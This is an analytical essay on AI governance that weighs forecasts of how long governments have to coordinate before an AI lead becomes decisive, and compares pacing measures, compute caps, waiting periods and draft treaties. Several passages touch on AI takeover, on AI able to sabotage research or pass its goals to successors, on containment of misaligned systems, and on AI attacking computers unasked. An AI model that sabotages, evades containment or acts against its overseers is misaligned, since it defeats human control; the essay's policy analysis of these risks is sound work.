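The longer figures apply only if none of the earlier events ends the bargaining. Suppose superintelligence alone doesn't end it, people lose control in 30% of possible futures, and the missile shield works in half of the rest. The window then lasts nine months in 30% of futures, four years in 35% and 11 years in 35%, so the median is four years. If the chance of losing control is 60% instead, the median drops to nine months. The two medians differ only because of how well the analyst thinks people can control AI, which improves at the same speed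 in both cases.

### How far software can improve on fixed chips

Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether a long software explosion, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months, could happen with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the chance of this in the next three years is 10–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50%.

Part of this disagreement is about whether the returns parameter exceeds 1, which depends largely on how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research. Another part is about how soon software would reach its limits. According to Forethought, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that an explosion would improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude, whereas Forethought expects at least several. One order of magnitude is worth roughly a year of progress at the ordinary pace. A rival six months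 behind might still recover if the leader gained one extra year of progress, but might have nothing left to bargain with if the leader gained ten.

Even so, the gap between a 20% chance and a 50% chance is smaller than "months" and "decades" suggest. Patel reports that the two men do not see a huge difference between their probabilities, and that both think the world needs a serious plan in either case. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, although his median for full automation is 2040. In August, Lifland's range for an Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2070. Much of the spread from months to decades therefore exists within individual forecasts, and a government that planned only for Erdil's median would ignore an outcome to which he gives about a 20% chance.

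Individual forecasts can also change quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His reasons include METR's measurement at Anthropic, and Thomas Larsen, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, helped him with the essay. Patel's agreement with the project is therefore weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

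### Slow adoption and slow copying have opposite effects

People on both sides of the debate cite the slow spread of technology, but they often mean different things. Slow adoption by a country's own businesses and public services lengthens the window because it delays economic dominance, while slow diffusion to rivals shortens the window because it preserves the lead.

Electricity is a good precedent for slow adoption, but we can learn little from it about how long one country could keep a secret. If businesses took 15 years to adopt AI and rivals copied each advance within six months, nobody would get far ahead. But if an army adopted AI within a year and its rival needed three years to copy it, the rival could be in serious danger while economic statistics barely moved. Even then, the leader might need years to build weapons, which is the main reason forecasts put military dominance later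 than superintelligence.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The fast forecasts describe what happens if nobody deliberately slows AI development, a condition that most of the slower ones don't have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, some economists lowered their growth forecasts because of trade wars, conflict and political instability. Comparing the two kinds of forecast directly, as the first table does, therefore makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

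The condition matters most when the window is short. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable would delay the intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. A year's delay would at least double a window of under a year but lengthen Erdil's 13 years by only about 8%. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that delay for a milder rule, which would make companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research.

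### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that could become superintelligent and act for itself. They separate the steps by which a discovery changes the economy. Scientists discovered the principles of electromagnetism, other people turned these into useful products, and factories and households then had to adopt the products. Faster progress at the first step does not necessarily speed up the others. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society can adjust to AI gradually, and there is no single date after which agreement becomes pointless.

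Narayanan restated the view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the published version of his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but says that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made his case again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

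The view fits some of the evidence from late 2026 well. METR measured progress inside one company, and such progress can double in speed while hospitals and law firms carry on much as before. A country's power also depends on factories and weapons, and even superintelligence would not provide new ones overnight.

It applies less well to AI research itself. Narayanan says the question of how to adapt has reached software engineers and AI researchers first. Their work determines how long takeoff lasts, and an AI company can use a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for customers. His own exception may therefore happen next. Some events that would close the window also need very little adoption. One government could use AI for cyberattacks, or one company could lose control of a system, before most businesses had changed how they work.

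Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Averaging the estimates does not produce one, because the midpoint between one year and 30 years is about 15, which neither side believes. A government would do better to prepare for both possibilities than to plan for a date in between.

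### What economists expect

Moll and Imas accept much of what the fast forecasters say about AI. They think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But they expect AI to affect economic growth with "long and variable lags", and consider growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Since they do not dispute what AI can do, the breakthroughs of late 2026 are not evidence against their forecast.

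At 4.5% annual growth, an economy takes about 16 years to double, and a six-month lead amounts to only about 2% of output. Amodei has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year, but even at 15% the same lead would amount to about 7%. If Moll and Imas are right, one country is very unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, who expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year and gave a 14% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario AI outperforms all software engineers, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial work. Even then, the median economist forecast only 3.5% growth, and the economists' 80% range for 2050 reached no higher than 7%. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise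 productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

The survey ended before METR's report and the Navier–Stokes solution, so 14% may now be too low for the software half of the scenario. That reasoning doesn't extend to the robots, since for 2027 Erdil expects only that AI will be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Raising the probability would also change the growth forecast very little. If the 2.5% forecast is an average that gives the rapid scenario a weight of 14%, the other scenarios average about 2.3%, and raising the weight to 60% lifts the forecast only to about 3%. So the economists and people like Aschenbrenner, who has written of growth of 30% a year or more, disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

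Economic models can also give very different answers depending on their assumptions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses one model for three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes a similar case from 2024, in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Daron Acemoglu with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion.

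Current statistics support the economists. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Its effects on jobs and productivity appeared small. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the autumn's advances, but those would hardly show up in national statistics yet.

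METR's report doesn't seem to have alarmed macroeconomists either. In a poll from 30 November, more than three weeks after the report, they expected ordinary growth to continue (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Such a collapse could lengthen the window by slowing the supply of new chips, but it would not rule out a short one. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), Negele, Juijn and colleagues note the argument that the internet changed society even though the dotcom bubble burst. They think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

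Acemoglu's recent position shows that doubts about superintelligence don't necessarily imply a long window. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), from October, he agrees that current models are impressively capable but suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. That term fits AI that solves hard problems but also attacks computers without being asked to. If he is right, AI wouldn't need to become superintelligent to do serious damage, so the damage could come much sooner.

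The economists therefore give strong reasons to doubt rapid economic dominance, but only weak reasons to doubt the events that would close the window fastest. Someone could consistently accept a forecast of 4% growth for 2027 and expect people to lose control of AI in 2028.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The disagreement over software could narrow within about a year. If no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, the fastest forecasts will have been wrong. Measurements like METR's at other companies would show whether Anthropic is unusual, and the experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed could show how much a shortage of chips slows research. But more measurements won't settle much if outsiders can't check them. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mentions Anthropic's redactions to METR's report alongside the company's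 plan to go public that month at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

Some predictions for 2027 won't help settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them to come true. Erdil thinks AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, and Kokotajlo wouldn't be very surprised if it could. Slow economic growth in 2027 wouldn't show which of them is right either. Statistics on adoption and productivity will eventually show whether the economists are right about lags, but that could take many years, and the window for coordination might close first.

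Evidence will do less to settle how a lead in AI becomes power. Nobody can safely test whether a missile shield would stop a real nuclear attack, or find out in advance whether a dominant country would keep its promises. People's values also affect which event they treat as closing the window. An official who would accept a 5% chance of losing control of AI in return for a better deal has more time to negotiate than one who would accept only 0.1%, even if they agree on what AI can do.

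## Can the window be lengthened on purpose?

The fast forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, but companies and governments could. In autumn 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than they could. Researchers have since estimated that pacing measures one country could take alone would lengthen the window by between a few days and about a year, and that an international agreement might lengthen it by a decade or more.

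### Making each new model wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period for every frontier model that is significantly more capable than the last. For 60 to 90 days, its developer could not use the new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

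The day after the essay appeared, Lifland (2026) published estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a cap on research computing.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, about 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
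| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, about 3.5–5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

A wait slows a company's research only a little at first because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it, and AI's contribution, the extra 0.7, doubles every five months. A model two months older would contribute about 0.53, so progress would slow by only 10%.

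The same wait slows progress much more once progress is fast. If AI made progress ten times as fast and its contribution doubled every month, a model two months older would contribute only a quarter as much, and progress would slow by about two-thirds. This helps explain why a wait delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about twice as long as it delays a Superhuman AI Researcher. The delays also build up, because a late model also delays work on the next one.

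Postponing a single training run has a much smaller effect because the research doesn't stop. The company can spend the six weeks looking for improvements to include in the run and can keep improving its finished models. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low, but even several times that would be a small gain.

The estimates for the 60–90-day wait are generous because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027, about a month after Amodei proposed it, and covers every small improvement to a model. They are also medians of very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's figures of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait agree well with these estimates, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they are not an independent check.

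A waiting period also needs a clear starting point, since companies produce many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the wait when a company gives an auditor a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights. Until the wait ends, the company may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90. The company could keep training the model in the meantime, because a ban on further training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

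A much longer wait would slow progress more. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the example with a 1.7-fold speed-up, that would slow progress by 29% instead of 10%. It would also postpone the point at which AI becomes capable of sabotaging research or passing its own goals to its successor.

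### Capping the chips used for research

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for safety and other research that does not improve capabilities. Under a cap, most of the 64% would go to customers and safety research instead.

To show it was keeping to the cap, the company would record every job on its chips. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An independent auditor would check them.

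If a company cut research from 64% to 15% of its chips, its researchers would have less than a quarter of their former computing power. Research would go about half as fast if it followed the square-root rule that fits Parrack's comparison of American and Chinese laboratories. A year's progress would then take about two years, so an intelligence explosion that was about a year away would be delayed by about a year, which is consistent with Larsen and Dean's estimate. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

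Some work makes AI both safer and more capable, and Larsen and Dean would count all of it towards the cap. Companies could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling research, but Larsen and Dean estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, and its research would be about 18% faster than the cap allowed.

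Waiting periods need the same kind of audit. Otherwise, a company could break the rule by running its new model on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Compute caps and waiting periods also work well together. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long term. The post recommends using both if possible, and otherwise whichever is politically easier.

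### The rebound when a limit ends

Some of the time gained by limiting AI training can disappear when the limit ends. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other kinds of pacing. Companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit. They could use all the methods at once when it ended, and a rival might steal them before then.

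Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Almost every kind of pacing creates one. A company under a compute cap can move its chips back to research, and a company under a waiting period already has the better model. If companies quickly made up six months of progress after a 12-month limit ended, the limit would have gained only six months, and regulators would have to deal with the made-up progress almost at once. Gradually lifting a limit reduces this problem. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

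A limit on pretraining might also miss the progress that matters most. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that companies could turn today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher through later stages of training alone. That system could then probably build smarter AI without breaking the perplexity limit.

### How much time would be enough?

Amodei wants more time for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He wrote in September that with an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

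In November he again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The measures Amodei has proposed so far would not provide the time he asks for. Even a 90-day wait gains only about five months before Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He later wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50, because Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. A compute cap would come closer to what Amodei wants, since a 15% cap might gain a year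 by itself.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small will probably take many years of slowdown. The American lead is only a few months, so the United States could not slow down for that long unless China did too. Lifland suspects that Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could be enough, because the November essay contains little about international coordination, though Amodei does not say so outright.

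Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments should prepare for an even longer halt. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that a halt might need to last decades. Even if alignment proved easy, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

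The length of delay needed depends largely on how much AI can speed up safety research. If automated researchers could do ten years of alignment work in one, a short delay could be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems might not solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if their goals were wrong. Lifland is also unconvinced by the companies' plans to automate safety research. Nobody has measured how much each month of delay reduces the risk, so estimates of "a year or two" and "many years" both rest on judgements about how hard alignment is.

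A government could also tie the pace of development to the risk instead of setting a fixed delay. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best approach in principle and give the example of limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month. Even that limit would allow a cumulative risk of about 11% over a year. It would also require assessors to tell a risk of 1% from one of 3%, which nobody can currently do reliably.

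### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would not do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume it from a worse position. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing, because a government could speed up or slow down as conditions changed, but complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve.

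Parrack replies that the United States has room to slow down because of its nine-to-one advantage in chips. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, so it could cut back its research and still keep pace.

A rough calculation shows that if both laboratories used 64% of their chips for research, the American one could cut its share to 18% and still match its rival's research computing. Under a 15% cap, its research would be about 10% slower than the Chinese laboratory's, and it would lose about one month of its lead each year.

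The lead would shrink faster if China put all its chips into one project. Suppose three American companies each had a third of the American total and kept to the 15% cap, while China used 64% of its chips for research. Each American company's research would be about 16% slower than China's, so its lead would shrink by about two months a year. A six-month lead would last about three years, which is long enough for Amodei's year or two but not for the many years Lifland wants.

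These figures assume that the two sides' models are equally good and that China does not steal or copy American work. Lifland and colleagues point out that pacing in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei gives a similar answer. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills for this purpose, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is much less than a joint slowdown, but it gives the two governments some practice in sharing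 information about AI.

### Plan A: a slowdown until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a year-by-year scenario of its preferred agreement. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 if nobody had acted. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

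The plan assumes that the two governments do not trust each other. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. Both countries move these chips to licensed data centres, where each can monitor the other. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

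In the early 2030s the two countries start training more capable AI again, under a shared limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when their AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people. They use these systems mainly for alignment research, in secure data centres designed to contain them even if the systems turn out to have the wrong goals. Companies publish everything about their AI except the weights, so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*.

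The plan waits no longer than 2040 because the agreement might not last. Russia suspended the last major nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after only a few years. A country might also run a secret project on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors failed to find. The AI Futures Project thinks such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This is consistent with the square-root rule, under which having 1.5% of the chips would make research about eight times slower. But better chips and algorithms would make secret projects easier every year.

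In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter thought that severe limits on the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures, even if algorithms kept improving, and favoured imposing them. Another feared that someone would find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers could tell one another. Kokotajlo replied that such secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

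The group has other plans in case Plan A fails or proves unsuitable. Plan S is a much longer halt, and Kokotajlo says it might be better than Plan A. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He says it should then try very hard to negotiate either plan. If China insisted on racing, the United States would turn to Plan B, in which it develops AI as slowly as it can without losing and tries to slow China down.

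### The draft treaty: a halt with no end date

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that is a detailed version of Plan S. A council led by the United States and China would govern it, and other countries would join over time. The main rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
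|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | No restriction |

Nobody would be allowed to train another model with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

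The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a company that stayed at the same limit could, after five years, match a model that would take 243 times as much computing power to train today. The ban would directly affect only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and their intelligence services to check that it was working.

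The halt would end only when conditions were safe enough, which might mean alignment researchers had a years-long record of success. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, so they propose building up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency.

Stopping has become harder since they wrote it. They wanted to stop before anyone trained AI that could automate a large part of AI research. They warned that if such AI already existed, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and inspections would be more intrusive. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that a treaty signed in 2027 would need at least some of those controls.

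### Breakout time

Any country could leave an agreement, and its breakout time is how long it would then need to build superintelligence. That has to be longer than the time other countries need to notice and respond. If they needed two months to notice and four to stop the project, a breakout time of a year would leave a margin of six months, but three months would be too short.

Scher and colleagues think the breakout time could be short if countries kept their chips. If the treaty required dismantling both the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still let countries keep the chips, because dismantling them would make the treaty harder to accept and deprive people of the AI they already use. They rely instead on strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules.

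Plan A would shorten the breakout time because the two countries would build more data centres, learn from each other's published research and develop AI as capable as the best human experts. By the scenario's estimate, only two months would separate Top-Expert-Dominating AI from superintelligence without a deal. A country that left the agreement in the mid-2030s with its chips and models intact might therefore be only months from superintelligence, even after years of delay.

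To prevent this, the plan includes what AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The United States would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia. Both countries would then have to rebuild before they could race.

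This works only if both countries really would destroy their chips and neither has a large hidden supply. If they kept their chips and the agreement collapsed in 2036, they could have less time to negotiate a new one than they had before they signed the old one.

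## What should institutions do if the window is weeks, months, years or decades?

Nobody knows how long governments will have, so they need to decide which preparations to start first. For planning, the window starts when the main governments accept that they need an agreement, since serious negotiations can't begin sooner. Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that the critical question is how fast AI progress turns into an advantage compared with how fast other states adapt. Six months could therefore be enough only for a government that had already prepared.

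The time available also depends on who is willing to act. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives about ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government acts, and two to nine months if a leading company acts alone.

### Weeks

*The Scramble*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that the first serious response to superintelligence will look more like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days in October 1962, than like treaty talks. A president and perhaps 15 advisers would make hard-to-reverse choices with poor information and no time to train a bureaucracy.

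If the window lasts only a few weeks, a government can use only the powers, contacts and information it already has. It could order companies to stop training if a law allows it, watch large data centres by satellite if it has a list of them, and call its rival if someone in the other capital will answer. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions written in advance. These would let a government demand data from companies, restrict AI systems temporarily and activate its contacts abroad, within limits that courts enforce.

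They draw part of this lesson from WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The National Cyber Security Centre was new, but it had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response in Britain. No international body had the authority or the procedures to coordinate a response across countries, and the attack changed international rules very little.

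If only weeks remained, creating an agency or inventing a way to verify AI training would be wasted effort. A draft treaty would help only if both sides had already settled its main terms.

### Months

Governments can set up simple arrangements within months. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a similar time, a president could issue executive orders, the leading companies could agree on waiting periods or limits on research computing, and two or three states could make a narrow deal.

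*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, suggests that under such a deal the United States and China might tell each other about their progress in AI and check each other's large data centres, without limiting anything at first. *The Scramble* also favours a rough interim deal that gains time for a better one. Inspectors would rely on spies, satellites, site visits and export records, because governments would not trust new verification technology on the first day.

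The United States might be able to stop first and negotiate afterwards. *The Scramble* guesses that China would then need 10 to 14 months to catch up, while Scher and colleagues estimated six. If the shorter estimate is right, a government that relied on the longer one could lose its lead halfway through the talks.

A crisis would not guarantee a quick deal. Wilkinson and colleagues think cooperation is most likely when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls on all the major powers equally, and experts and institutions in that field already have authority. An AI accident that shut down banks everywhere might meet these conditions, but one that damaged only American companies might lead to accusations against China.

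If the window is only months, governments would waste their time trying to get every country to sign an agreement or waiting for verification technology that takes a year or two to develop. They would also need some things already in place, above all a record of who owns the world's AI chips. Marsh thinks the United States could start compiling that record now, using its intelligence services abroad and its legal powers at home.

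### Years

A window of several years makes a treaty with real inspections possible, but only if governments start early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. A government with a four-year window could finish negotiating a similar treaty and still run out of time before it took effect. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020, but its member states did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until 2025, and much of the critical guidance was still missing or non-binding.

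Drafting treaties in advance can save time. The United States had fully drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, years before other countries were ready to agree to them in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare AI treaties in the same way. Each draft would set out the main obligations and include separate parts that negotiators could add or remove to suit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the treaty where possible.

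Inspectors also need equipment and training. Marsh proposes a kit that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, so that a treaty would not require companies to switch off chips that earn them money. Designing the kit, testing it on small data centres and training a few thousand installers and auditors could all begin before any talks. Waiting makes monitoring harder, because China is learning to make more of its own chips and the world has more chips to track every year.

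Governments would waste a window of this length by waiting for perfect verification before signing anything, or by relying on temporary orders, which a new president or party leader could cancel.

### Decades

With decades, ordinary institutions have time to make mistakes and correct them. Regulators can see how companies respond to a rule and revise it, and courts can settle who pays when AI causes harm. Slow work also has time to produce results. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the examples of teaching students about AI safety, supporting junior politicians, and helping a strong AI safety field develop in China.

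The main danger is that a bad rule will last. A training limit that suits today's models might ban harmless ones in ten years, or miss dangerous ones that need less computing power. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality* (2026), therefore want governments to prepare to regulate rather than regulate heavily now. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, the ability to test models, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They think these measures would cost taxpayers some money but hardly burden companies.

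Building this capacity takes a long time, so they argue that governments can't wait until the risks are obvious. Their plan suits a long window best, but the reporting rules and testing staff would also help in a short one. In an emergency, though, recognising a dangerous model would not be enough. An agency without the power to stop it would have to ask for a new law.

If there are decades left, crash programmes and rules tied to particular models are a poor use of resources. Treaties still need maintenance over that time. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last major American–Russian nuclear arms treaty, expired in 2026.

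### A three-year treaty or a three-month deal?

A planner who doesn't know how long the window will last can compare options by assigning a probability to each possible length. Suppose a verified treaty takes three years, a weaker emergency deal takes three months, and an agreement that comes too late is worth nothing. For now, assume also that a window of "months" lasts longer than three months and a window of "years" lasts longer than three years.

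The table shows three planners with different beliefs. The last column divides the chance that the emergency deal is ready in time by the chance that the treaty is.

| Planner expects | Weeks | Months | Years | Decades | Emergency deal ready in time | Treaty ready in time | The treaty is the better choice if it achieves more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short window | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 30% | 2.7 times as much |
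| Almost anything | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 times as much |
| A long window | 5% | 10% | 40% | 45% | 95% | 85% | 1.1 times as much |

If the treaty achieves twice as much as the emergency deal, the first planner should choose the deal and the other two should choose the treaty. If it achieves three times as much, all three should choose the treaty, even the first, who thinks it will probably come too late. Someone who believes an emergency deal would achieve almost nothing can therefore reasonably work on a treaty while expecting a short window.

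The result depends on how long the windows described as "years" last. If half of them last less than three years, the second planner's chance of finishing the treaty falls from 60% to about 43%, and the treaty has to achieve 2.1 times as much. If an advance draft cut the negotiations to 18 months and all of those windows lasted at least that long, the chance would return to 60%. That would help this planner as much as making the treaty about 40% more effective.

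Governments can also make the emergency deal first and then negotiate the treaty. If we again assume that "years" always means more than three years, and that the deal is worth 1 and the treaty 3, then the second planner can expect an average value of 0.9 from the deal alone, 1.8 from the treaty alone, and 2.1 from both in sequence. If the deal slowed AI enough to turn a third of the months-long windows into years-long ones, the sequence would be worth 2.3.

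But a weak deal could make governments complacent. With these numbers, signing the deal first is worse than going straight for the treaty if it reduces the chance of a later treaty by more than a quarter. An expiry date could help, because governments would have to return to the talks or publicly let the deal lapse. It would also make it easier for either side to leave, so negotiators should set the date late enough for the treaty to be ready.

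### How to tell when a lead is becoming permanent

A government can learn more about the window's length over time, although the planning example treats it as fixed. RAND advises governments to watch for a shift from convergence, in which the follower is catching up, to divergence, in which the gap keeps growing. A large gap that is shrinking may be less dangerous than a small one that has started to widen.

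The size of the gap is a poor early warning. In RAND's illustrative cases, an intelligence explosion and a technological dead end look the same while the leader's initial head start lasts, and diverge only afterwards. This follows from how RAND set up the cases, but a real government could face the same problem. RAND therefore recommends tracking the strength of the feedback. Useful measures include how fast each side is putting AI to work, how much of its income it reinvests in hardware, and how much its models improve with use.

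RAND also advises governments to fit their response to the cause of the lead. In its simulations, restrictions on chips and supply chains worked far better against a lead that grew through reinvestment than against one that grew because AI was improving itself. A government that mistook self-improvement for reinvestment could spend years on export controls while the gap became impossible to close.

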